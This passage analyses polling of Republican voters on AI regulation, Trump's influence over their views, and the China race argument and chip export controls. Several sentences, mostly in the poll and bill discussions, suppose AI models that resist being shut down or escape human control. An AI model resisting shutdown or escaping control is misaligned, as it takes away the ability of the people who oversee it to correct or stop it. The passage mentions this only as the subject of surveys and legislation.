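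The majorities are larger when pollsters ask Republicans to rank safety against speed or innovation. Gallup found in 2025 that 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77% of Republicans polled in May 2026 said protecting the public interest should come before promoting innovation.

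Gallup's question usefully included a tradeoff, but it asked about *maintaining* rules without specifying any, at a time when federal law had few written for AI safety. Some respondents may have pictured rules that did not exist. The question also grouped AI safety with data security, which is a much more familiar worry than a model that resists shutdown.

A third survey on the same trade-off, *Trump and AI* (2026), is harder to trust because it names neither its pollster nor its sponsor, so readers cannot check who paid for it or how accurate the pollster's past results were. The one-page sheet reports results from 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 15 and 16 September. Republicans put safety ahead of innovation by 73% to 18%, with 10% unsure. This is close to the result Fox obtained from a Democratic and a Republican firm working together, so it may well be about right, but the survey adds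 little and would not deserve much weight on its own.

Both surveys offered voters an easy choice, since few people oppose safety, however it is defined. In December 2025, Fox gave voters a harder choice, between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Majorities in every group still preferred care, but Republicans were more willing than Democrats to favor speed, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

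The evidence on what Republicans think of testing AI models before release comes from a separate survey by a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement that Bannon signed. The institute published the results on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump refused to sign the draft order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that 79% of the Republican voters surveyed favoured government testing of AI models before release, and 87% favoured giving the government power to block models that threaten national security.

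More Republicans supported letting the government block dangerous AI models than having it test models, even though blocking is a far stronger measure. This is probably because the question about blocking covered only models that threaten national security. A respondent who accepts that a model is such a threat has little reason to want it released. In practice, people would dispute whether a given model was that dangerous, and officials could hardly settle the dispute without tests. At least 8% of these voters wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models but did not say they wanted it to test for the danger. Perhaps they would leave the testing to someone else, or perhaps they just reacted to the words "national security".

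The 79% also doesn't show whether Republican voters side with Hawley or the White House. Both accept some government testing but disagree about whether companies should be free to refuse it, and voters who support testing may not have considered that question. The 87% result is closest to support for the emergency power in Obernolte's bill. It is weaker evidence that voters support the approval before release that Bannon wants.

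The institute wants these policies. Michael Kleinman, its head of U.S. policy, told Kahn that Republicans call for "common sense guardrails" once a technology harms their lives and communities. The numbers may still be accurate, but a sponsor chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the answers. An independent pollster could check the results by asking Republicans whether companies should have to submit to testing, and by mentioning that testing might cause delays.

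Sacks and Vance want developers to take responsibility for their products, but few Republicans seem to believe that developers will. *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, published by Common Dreams, reports a Tavern Research poll of 2,257 likely voters. Among Republicans, 18% trusted AI companies to "adequately prioritize safety", and 74% said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. The poll's sponsor, Demand Progress, was campaigning against federal preemption of state AI laws when it published the results in December 2025. Even if the poll's wording doubled Republicans' distrust, 18% is low enough to remain a problem for Sacks.

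Republicans do not have great faith in the government either. In May 2026 they were divided over whether federal policy would ensure AI is used properly, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. In AP-NORC's October poll, only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten said neither party was. A voter can want rules and still expect Washington to write bad ones, and opponents of a particular bill can appeal to that doubt.

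### A pause or a ban

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September about a bill that Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar were about to introduce. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63% of Republicans supported the proposal, nine points below Democratic support.

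Republicans' 63% support for the pause and the ban is startling, since Trump and Vance reject the policy and it goes well beyond Hawley's own bill. But the figure should be read cautiously. With 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction, at least 39% want both measures without rating that risk high. This subtraction is rough because the two polls sampled different groups a month apart. Some of the 39% may reasonably think that even a modest risk of extinction justifies a pause. Others may want a pause because of jobs, or may have agreed because the proposal sounded safer.

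The proposal also combined two measures, so a Republican who wanted to ban superintelligence but keep improving today's chatbots had to accept or reject both.

Some respondents support both a pause in AI development and careful development. In a national survey in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proved it safe. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both, although the two policies are strictly incompatible. Many of them presumably meant that they wanted more caution, in whatever form.

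When CBS and YouGov offered slowing down as an option, most Americans chose it, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. Reuters and Ipsos got a less definite answer the same week, when 55% of adults said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Nearly a third were unsure or did not answer. These are national figures, but CBS found that opinion did not closely follow party, which suggests that Republican support for a pause may also shrink when a poll offers a milder option.

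The definition of superintelligence matters too. Sanders and Casar would ban programs that surpass human cognition and can resist being shut down, so their definition includes the danger. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, which defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. In that survey, 58% opposed companies building it. That is ten points below the national support for the Sanders–Casar proposal, though the proposal's other provisions may account for some of the difference.

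Republican support for a pause may also depend on whether other countries take part. In Fox's May poll, six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats preferred coordination with other countries. The Republican preference is at odds with Sanders's hope of a treaty with China. It also complicates the position of Republicans who say they could accept a pause only if China paused too, since a joint pause would probably require coordination.

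### The Republican results together

Quotation marks in the table show exact wording from the pollster or the news report. Each sample listed includes all respondents, not just Republicans, except in the Future of Life Institute's poll.

| Topic | Pollster and sponsor | Dates and sample | Question or choice | Republican answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General worry | AP-NORC | October 2026; adults | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | About half "too fast" | Los Angeles Times |
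| General worry | YouGov for The Economist | 29 May–1 June 2026; adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 66% too quickly | YouGov |
| General worry | Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 adults | AI is good or bad for society | 47% bad, 51% good | ABC News |
| General worry | The Harris Poll for Axios | May 2026; general public | Change in opinion of AI over the past year | 44% more positive | Axios |
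| Extinction | Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October 2026; adults | Risk of "human extinction due to the growth of AI" | 24% high risk | ABC News |
| Regulation | Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October 2026; adults | Whether the federal government does enough to regulate AI | 54% not enough | ABC News |
| Regulation | Ipsos for Reuters | Six days to 5 October 2026; registered voters | Stricter government regulation | 61% support | CNA |
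| Regulation | Gallup | 2025; adults | Keep rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly | 79% keep rules | Gallup |
| Safety or innovation | Beacon Research and Shaw & Company for Fox News | 15–18 May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Protect public interests or promote innovation | 77% protect the public | Fox News |
| Safety or innovation | Unnamed | 15–16 September 2026; 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 73% safety, 18% innovation | *Trump and AI* |
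| Testing | Future of Life Institute | Published 22 May 2026; Republican voters | Government testing of models before release | 79% in favour | Kahn |
| Power to block | Future of Life Institute | Published 22 May 2026; Republican voters | Government power to block models that threaten national security | 87% in favour | Kahn |
| Pause and ban | Data for Progress | September 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 63% support | Common Dreams |

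### The margin of error for 350 Republicans

A typical national poll reaches about 1,000 people, perhaps 350 of them Republicans. The reported margin of error, usually three or four points, applies to the whole sample. The margin for Republicans alone is wider.

For a simple random sample of 350 people who split evenly, the margin of error at the 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 350) = 0.052, or ±5.2 percentage points. Pollsters then give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. This reduces precision, and statisticians measure the loss with a "design effect". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a survey in February and March. Multiplying 5.2 by the square root of 1.68, about 1.3, gives a margin of ±6.8 points.

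Published margins of error are in the same range. AP-NORC (2026) reported 6.4 points for 378 Republicans in February and 5.9 points for 412 in May. Ipsos (2026) achieved a Republican margin of 2.6 points in June, but only by interviewing 4,531 people.

A margin of error of 6.8 points leaves the 73% to 18% result clear, but the 73%, 77% and 79% in the table are too close to rank. ABC's 54% does not securely establish a majority for more regulation on its own, because even a four-point margin of error would have needed at least 600 Republicans, before any loss of precision from weighting. The 61% in the Reuters poll makes that majority more believable.

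The margin of error for the difference between two subsamples of this size is nearly 10 points (6.8 × √2). YouGov's 66% and AP-NORC's "about half" differ by around 15 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. It assumes random selection, but *Trump and AI* used web panels, whose members generally volunteer. It also excludes the effect of question wording, which moved the national answer on human survival by 29 points in the two Ipsos polls, more than four times the margin for 350 Republicans.

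### Differences among Republicans

The division pollsters have measured best is between MAGA Republicans and the rest of the party. About six in ten Republicans in the ABC poll were MAGA Republicans, and they approved of Trump's handling of AI far more than other Republicans did. They were also the group most in favour of building more data centres, at 53%. ABC's article does not report their answers on regulation or extinction separately, so it does not show whether they fear AI less than other Republicans or just support Trump more.

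The evidence suggests that Republican women are warier of AI than Republican men, but it comes mostly from polls of the general public. Navigator Research found that 57% of men had a favourable view of AI, while women were unfavourable by seven points, and women in Fox's December poll were more inclined than men to go slowly. Because men are more likely than women to be Republicans, some of the apparent difference between the parties may be a difference between men and women. Separating the two would require comparing Republican women with Republican men.

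Polls conflict on how age affects views of AI. In December, Fox News found voters under 30 more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace, but a month later it found the older voters more likely to say AI was moving too fast. In May, 88% of the older group put the public interest before innovation, compared with 66% of the younger group. But AP-NORC and ABC both found in October that younger people had a more negative view of AI. These contradictions may come from the questions, since a young person can resent AI for threatening a first job and still have little interest in regulation. Young voters also lean left, so their answers are a poor guide to what young Republicans think. Subsamples of young Republicans would be tiny. With 50 respondents and the same design effect as before, the margin of error is about 18 points.

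There is even less evidence on how Republ
icans' views differ by education. CBS found in May that majorities at every level of education doubted that government policy would ensure the proper use of AI, but that finding covers all Americans, not Republicans alone.

Religion ought to matter to Republican voters' views on AI, given how much Allen and Steinhauser emphasize it. Kahn writes that many religious Christians are deeply suspicious of AI and regard it as a kind of false god, but he gives no figure. The three dozen or so church leaders who signed the Humans First letter want dangerous models to require government approval, but their congregations may not agree. A pollster could test whether religion matters by asking Republicans how often they attend services and whether they would still object to a superintelligence that experts had shown to be safe.

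## Whether Republican voters follow Trump on AI

Trump opposes the AI regulation that most Republican voters tell pollsters they want. Political scientists have two opposing accounts of how such a gap closes, either that voters move toward their leader's position or that the leader moves toward theirs.

One possibility is that voters follow their leaders. Most people have weak opinions about unfamiliar policies and adopt the views of politicians they already trust, which political scientists call following elite cues. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people who notice a political message tend to accept it unless they know enough to see that it clashes with their values, and that they answer polls with whatever comes to mind. Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) and found that voters who learned where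 the candidates stood on a policy mostly adopted the position of the candidate they already liked, and seldom changed candidates over it. If this holds for AI policy, Republican support for stricter rules will fall as voters learn that Trump opposes them.

The rival account is that Republican voters' worry about AI comes from their own experience and values. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up, or who believes that nothing should supersede man, can form an opinion on AI without following a politician. If this account is right, Republican leaders will have to change their positions to match their voters'.

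Lenz also found that voters judge politicians on results, above all on the economy. Republican approval of Trump's handling of the economy fell from 79% in February 2026 to 63% in May, after the war with Iran had pushed up petrol prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Where Trump stands with Republicans nationally, according to the latest AP-NORC poll* (2026). But nobody has yet lived through an AI takeover, so Trump's word should count for more on catastrophic risk than on bills or jobs, which voters can judge from experience.

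### How a cue experiment works

If Trump's admirers oppose AI regulation, ordinary polls cannot show whether they adopted his position or admire him because they already disliked regulation.

An experiment gets round this by chance assignment. Researchers ask half the respondents, chosen at random, whether they support a policy. They tell the other half where Trump stands and then ask the same question. Because the two halves are alike on average, any difference beyond chance comes from the cue. Suppose 60% of Republicans support mandatory AI testing when nobody mentions Trump, and 48% support it after hearing that he opposes it. The effect is 48 − 60, or minus 12 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

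The difference between the cued and uncued halves can understate or overstate Trump's influence. Some people in the uncued half already know his position, which makes his influence look smaller than it is. But a survey also makes everyone in the cued half read the cue, which can make his influence look larger, because many people would never hear it in ordinary life.

The best-known experiment with Trump's own cues is in Barber and Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). During his first campaign, Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, including abortion, guns, health care and the minimum wage, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either position to him. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they randomly assigned about 1,300 Americans to three groups. One group heard his liberal statements, such as his support for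 a minimum wage above $10 an hour, another heard his conservative ones, and a control group heard nothing about Trump.

The liberal statements are the better test of whether conservatives follow Trump, because those who agree with his conservative statements may simply be expressing their own views. Many respondents moved toward the position attributed to Trump, whether it was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to do so.

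The sample was small for comparing Republicans between groups. If the groups were equal in size and about a third of each was Republican, each had about 145 Republicans. The margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 11 points for any single issue, so the pattern across many issues is more reliable than the result on any one.

The finding is also a problem for Sacks. If Republicans follow Trump in either direction, their support for light regulation could change as easily as their support for strict rules, and Trump could persuade many of them to back mandatory testing by endorsing it.

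### Who resists a cue

*Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cuetaking?* reports that people who care a great deal about an issue resist moving in the ideologically "wrong" direction but move more quickly in the "correct" one. Opposing regulation is usually the correct direction for a conservative, so caring about AI might make some Republicans quicker to follow Trump rather than resist him. That depends on whether they see AI rules as red tape or, as Hawley does, as a defence of workers and families. They have had little time to decide. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of legislators, found early bipartisan support for AI policy, partly because the parties had not yet established cues on it.

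Arguments can still persuade people who know that their party's leader disagrees. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers gave partisans 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed. The leaders' cues changed opinions, often by more than the messages did, but the researchers found no evidence that the cues made people less open to the arguments. So a good speech by Hawley should still persuade some Republicans who know that Trump disagrees, though Trump's position may sway more of them.

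Trade is a less encouraging precedent for Hawley. In *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, Guisinger (2021) ran a survey experiment before and after Trump's 2017 trip to China. She found that his followers reacted strongly to his cues and that trade messages had become less effective across party lines. She argues that voters' trade preferences now follow their partisanship. This makes it hard for them to hold a president to account for trade policy, because they adjust their views to match his.

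### Experiments on AI

No researchers seem to have published an experiment in which they told a randomly chosen group of Republicans where Trump stands on AI and measured the effect on their views, so the size of that effect is unknown. Researchers have studied closely related questions in several ways.

The closest study is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which told some partisans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones, to see whether people discount bad news about their own side. Participants learned which party had misused AI, but not what any leader thought about it. The survey is still useful as a record of Republican opinion before Trump's second term. Among its 1,477 Republican respondents, 41% agreed that companies should immediately stop building and using powerful AI, and that both should be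 "forbidden for the time being". On a scale from 1 (a strong focus on safety) to 7 (a strong focus on innovation), they averaged 3.1, slightly toward safety.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an online experiment registered to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026, participants reflect on part of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with AI's consequences. The experiment may show whether people's priorities change when they think of themselves as workers, which bears on the experience-and-values account. It does not mention Trump's position.

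The Institute for Family Studies showed voters quotations about AI from prominent people with the names removed. Voters agreed more with Hawley than with the investor Marc Andreessen, according to the institute's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. But voters usually know who is talking, and a full cue experiment would have shown the names to a second group to measure how much that matters. The institute also favours AI regulation and chose the quotations.

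### September 2026 as a test

Trump's posts of 14 September calling the danger a hoax gave Republican voters a very clear cue. No pollster appears to have asked Republicans the same question about AI shortly before and shortly after the posts, so the available comparisons are all rough.

The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 66% in YouGov's June poll to about half in AP-NORC's October poll, which is the finding most favourable to Trump. The national figure hardly changed, so if Republicans became that much less worried, other Americans must have become more worried, and the issue would be growing more partisan. But the drop may only reflect the pollsters' different methods.

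Republicans' answers to questions about priorities changed much less. In Fox News's May poll, 77% put innovation second, and in *Trump and AI*, the anonymous survey taken just after the posts, 73% did. The surveys used different wording and samples, but the share did not collapse in the two days after the posts. That is a short time, though, and many Republicans do not read Truth Social.

Trump had been promoting AI for well over a year by then, so earlier polls also offer some test of whether Republican voters follow him. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports similar results from March 2025 and April 2026. A majority of Republicans wanted stricter rules in the first survey, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it in the second. Support may have fallen slightly between the two, since the second result doesn't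 necessarily mean a majority. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that Annenberg's researchers found almost no gap between the parties in the spring of 2026 on whether the government had done too little about AI, compared with gaps of 65 to 76 points on most issues. If Trump's enthusiasm alone could persuade Republicans, some gap should have opened by then.

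Results were similar in a November 2025 poll about blocking state AI laws, a policy the White House had backed. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, 43% of Trump voters opposed the policy, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. The institute opposes the policy, and many respondents probably didn't know that Trump supported it.

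Opinion of OpenAI has become more partisan. Axios reports that the company's reputation was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026, and suggests that Trump's embrace may be reassuring people in his own party. Some of the change could also be due to Democrats souring on the company. Anthropic is harder to square with the idea that Republican voters follow Trump. It had infuriated the administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet its reputation differed by only one point between the parties. Republicans may have ignored Trump's quarrel with the company or been unaware of it.

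### The 42% who were unsure

YouGov's *Do you approve or disapprove of the way Donald Trump is handling artificial intelligence?* (2026), a poll dated 15 September, consists of one plainly worded question. Because the question names Trump, a loyal Republican can approve out of general goodwill while wanting the opposite policy. The poll is also a single reading taken the day after the posts, so it can't show a change. It is a better measure of whether AI hurts Trump than of whether Trump changes minds about AI.

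*Trump and AI* asked likely voters nearly the same question that day and the next. Among Republicans, 40% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. But none of the same Republicans were unsure about his presidency as a whole, which 77% approved of and 23% disapproved of.

Republicans are also much surer about Trump's handling of other issues. In a survey taken after the midterms, Ipsos (2026) found that 81% of Republicans approved of his handling of immigration, 61% of the economy and 50% of their own cost of living. Only 3% answered "don't know" on immigration and 4% on the economy. The two pollsters use different methods, but that doesn't explain a gap of nearly 40 points in "don't know" answers. On AI, 18% disapproved of Trump, close to the 15% who disapproved on immigration, his best issue. In September, far more Republicans were unsure about his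 handling of AI than disapproved of it.

Someone who believes that voters follow their leaders would say that 42% of Republicans like Trump, have not yet connected him with a position on AI, and will approve when they do. The survey partly supports this. Asked what Trump puts first in AI, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know. So more than half had not picked up his position, or had credited him with their own, even in the week when he was calling the danger a hoax. In Zaller's terms, they had not received the message, so they could not yet accept or reject it.

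But Republicans who disagree with Trump on AI may also say "not sure" because they like him and would rather not criticise him. Only 10% of Democrats were unsure about Trump on AI, and 86% disapproved, although they presumably knew no more about his AI policy than Republicans did. If Republicans judged the policy by their opinion of Trump as readily as Democrats seem to, far more than 40% of them would have approved.

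At least 15% of Republicans in this survey must have put safety first themselves while saying that Trump puts innovation first, because 73% and 42% add up to 115%. These people had noticed his position but didn't share it, at least not yet. The overlap could be as large as 42%, but the one-page sheet does not give the actual figure, which would be the most useful number in the survey.

Voters as a whole had become somewhat more decided by November. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, compared with 52% and 19% in *Trump and AI*. Hardly any Democrats approved in September, so if the seven-point rise in approval is real, much of it probably came from previously undecided Republicans. But a difference between the two pollsters could alone produce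 a rise that small.

### Two times his voters did not follow

Trump's influence over Republicans has been slipping. Dale (2026), in *Fact check*, reports that 65% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents said in April 2026 that the party's leaders should follow him, down from 71% in February. Republicans had also defied him before, most plainly over COVID-19 vaccination and the Epstein files.

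Trump's first administration paid for the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines, and he wanted credit for it. When he recommended the vaccines at a rally in Cullman, Alabama, in August 2021, part of the crowd booed, and he quickly added that people had their freedoms. That autumn, about six in ten Republicans and nine in ten Democrats told KFF, a health research group, that they had received at least one dose.

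Trump's endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccine still had some effect. Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) showed unvaccinated Republicans endorsements of the vaccine by Republican leaders, including Trump. Their intentions to get vaccinated were about 6% higher than those of a control group. But Trump was competing with conservative broadcasters and with his own earlier remarks playing down the virus.

The Epstein case is closer to AI, including in the language used. In July 2025 the Justice Department declined to release more of its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who had died in jail while facing sex-trafficking charges. Trump called the matter a hoax and called his supporters who cared about it weaklings. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, Republicans split very roughly into thirds between approving of his handling of it, disapproving and giving no clear answer. Not all of the unsure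 Republicans returned to supporting him. Four House Republicans, including Greene, signed a petition to force a vote, and in November Trump gave way and told his party to vote for release. The House passed the bill 427 to 1.

Resistance was possible in these cases because many Republicans already had firm opinions when Trump spoke. Doubts about vaccines had been spreading for months, and Trump's allies had spent years demanding the release of the Epstein files. On AI, voters who cannot say whether they approve of Trump's policy probably have no firm view of it.

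Republican voters also found it easier to defy Trump on vaccines and the Epstein files because the choices were simple. Anyone could decline a vaccine without asking a politician, and the main question about the Epstein bill was whether to make the files public. Voters can't individually opt out of a loss of control over AI, and those who want to prevent one have to choose among bills that differ on thresholds, approval and emergency powers.

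In both cases, Republicans could hear views opposed to Trump's from people they trusted, as they can on AI from Hawley, Bannon and Glenn Beck. They also had a powerful group to suspect, drug companies in one case and the people protecting Epstein's friends in the other. Most Republicans distrust AI companies too, but that can help Trump as well as Hawley, because it makes the companies' warnings easier to dismiss.

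On balance, Trump's followers seem more likely to take his lead on whether AI could destroy humanity, as they did on trade, than to resist it, as they did on the Epstein files. Their support for some regulation seems less likely to change, because it predates September and rests on several worries, some of them about things people encounter in daily life.

Even voters Trump fails to convince on AI may not punish him for it. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who led the Epstein petition, lost his Republican primary in May 2026 to a candidate Trump had picked, in the same week that AP-NORC recorded Republicans' discontent over the economy. Massie had also crossed Trump on other matters. Still, a senator who sees that 61% of Republican voters want stricter AI rules has to consider how many of them would support him if Trump opposed him.

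### An experiment that would settle it

Barber and Pope's design would suit AI because Trump has again given conflicting cues. He has called an AI takeover a hoax in posts, but he has also signed an accord under which companies are to monitor the alignment of their models. Researchers could truthfully tell some Republicans about the posts, others about the accord, and a control group about neither. A fourth group would read about the posts and Hawley's case for mandatory testing.

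All four would then answer separate questions on whether AI could escape human control and whether the government should require companies to have their products tested, even if this delayed their release. A survey some weeks earlier would have asked how much each person cared about AI and what they thought Trump's position was, early enough that the question would not bring him to mind during the experiment. The researchers would ask everyone again a month later, since short-lived opinions would have little effect.

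This would need about 10,500 Republicans, or about 2,600 per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference between two groups at the 95% confidence level. That assumes weighting reduces precision as much as it did in Annenberg's survey. A survey of that size is expensive, but the political committees that fought over AI in the 2026 elections could afford it.

Trump could largely set Republican opinion on AI if the posts cut support for mandatory testing by ten or fifteen points, the accord raised it, and both effects lasted at least a month. The party's leaders would have to adapt to their voters' views if the posts swayed only people who had said they didn't care about AI, or if Hawley's argument cancelled out the posts' effect.

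## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

A Republican can accept that AI might escape human control and still oppose slowing down for fear of handing China the lead. Senator Thom Tillis may be close to this position. In September 2026 he said the danger was not a hoax, but in July 2025 he had told The Dispatch that the Chinese Communist Party would "put their foot on the accelerator" while a patchwork of state rules held America back.

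The race argument is that if the United States slows down, China will not, and that a Chinese lead in AI would be worse than the risk of moving fast. Vance raised the first point in 2025, when he asked whether China would pause too.

The argument also depends on three other claims. The first is that China is close behind. If it were far behind, the United States could give up part of its lead and still stay ahead. The second is that the two governments could not verify each other's compliance with an agreement to slow down. If they could, an agreement would slow China as well. The third is that a country benefits from being first even if it cannot control what it has built.

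### The best case for staying ahead

Bessent summarised the argument on 20 November 2026, when he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On this view speed is a safety measure, because the country with the best models can find the holes in its own banks' software first. A defender of the administration could add that American companies answer to courts, voters and a free press, so if somebody is going to build a dangerous system, it is better that an American company does.

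How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead to China depends on the size of that lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after the September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said America would not put on the brakes and was at least a year ahead. If he is right, American companies could pause for six months while China carried on at full speed, and they would still be about six months ahead. If the real lead is two months, the same pause would lose it. Trump's claim therefore makes a short pause look less risky, but it doesn't support an open-ended one.

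Republicans also disagree about how far behind China is in making chips. Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind". John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House committee on China, argued in December 2025 that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had procured illegally through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. A more alarming figure appears in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), where a former congressman who opposes new export controls writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier. All three could be right, since a company can ship many mediocre chips, but each was defending a policy.

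### Selling chips to the other side

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee going to the US government. Companies use the H200 to train and run large AI models. Trump's first administration and Biden's had both kept the most powerful American AI chips out of China.

Critics on the right say this contradicts the race argument. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit."

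On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export-control law to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. The records show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

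The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that some buyers were added to the list only after Commerce had cleared their licences, which makes those approvals look less careless.

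The approvals covered about one and a half times as many chips as Huawei shipped in half a year. But few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. None had shipped by May, a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the chips. So the records are better evidence of what the administration was willing to sell than of damage to America's lead.

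### How the administration defends the sales

Officials argued in January that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). That month, Commerce also stopped presuming it would refuse licences for these sales and began reviewing them case by case. Under the new rule, an applicant had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product, according to the terms quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

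Mast defended the policy at first. Asked in December 2025 for the White House's reasoning, he answered "Dominate". He told Fox News, in *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*, that officials had a specific strategy for widening America's lead and its market share. The former congressman in Townhall says this could work because customers who build on American chips tend to adopt American software and services too, and are hard to win back once they leave. He voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and says foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts.

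This is a respectable argument about market share, but the race argument is supposed to explain why America must not slow development of its most capable models. An H200 helps whoever owns it in that race, because training a frontier model takes a lot of computing. The chip is only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, although Nvidia has now begun selling a line newer than Blackwell. A Republican who thinks a six-month delay in America would be a disaster should find it hard to approve 879,000 such chips for China.

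Bessent defended the sales by saying that the Chinese had ordered very few H200s because they wanted to build their own chips. That limits the harm, but it also suggests that the sales were not achieving their purpose, which was to make China depend on American technology.

### The export-control bills in the lame-duck Congress

Republicans had tried to restrict the chip trade well before the midterms. In January Mast's committee voted 42–2, with one member voting present, for his AI Overwatch Act. Sacks had objected to the bill, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the bill angered the MAGA base, which thought it undermined Trump's authority. Trump's policy in his first term had been to keep the best chips from China, so his supporters seem to have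 followed him when he changed course, though Axios doesn't measure how many did.

A scandal then gave the bills momentum, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In its account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in November to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vance pressed its directors.

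Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that by 3 December the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills will probably become law.

| Bill | What it would do | Republican sponsor |
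|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and stop Chinese AI firms renting advanced chips in data centres abroad | Mast; Senator Jim Banks |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported AI chips, so that smugglers cannot divert them | Representative Bill Huizenga |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, then apply American controls abroad | Senator Pete Ricketts |

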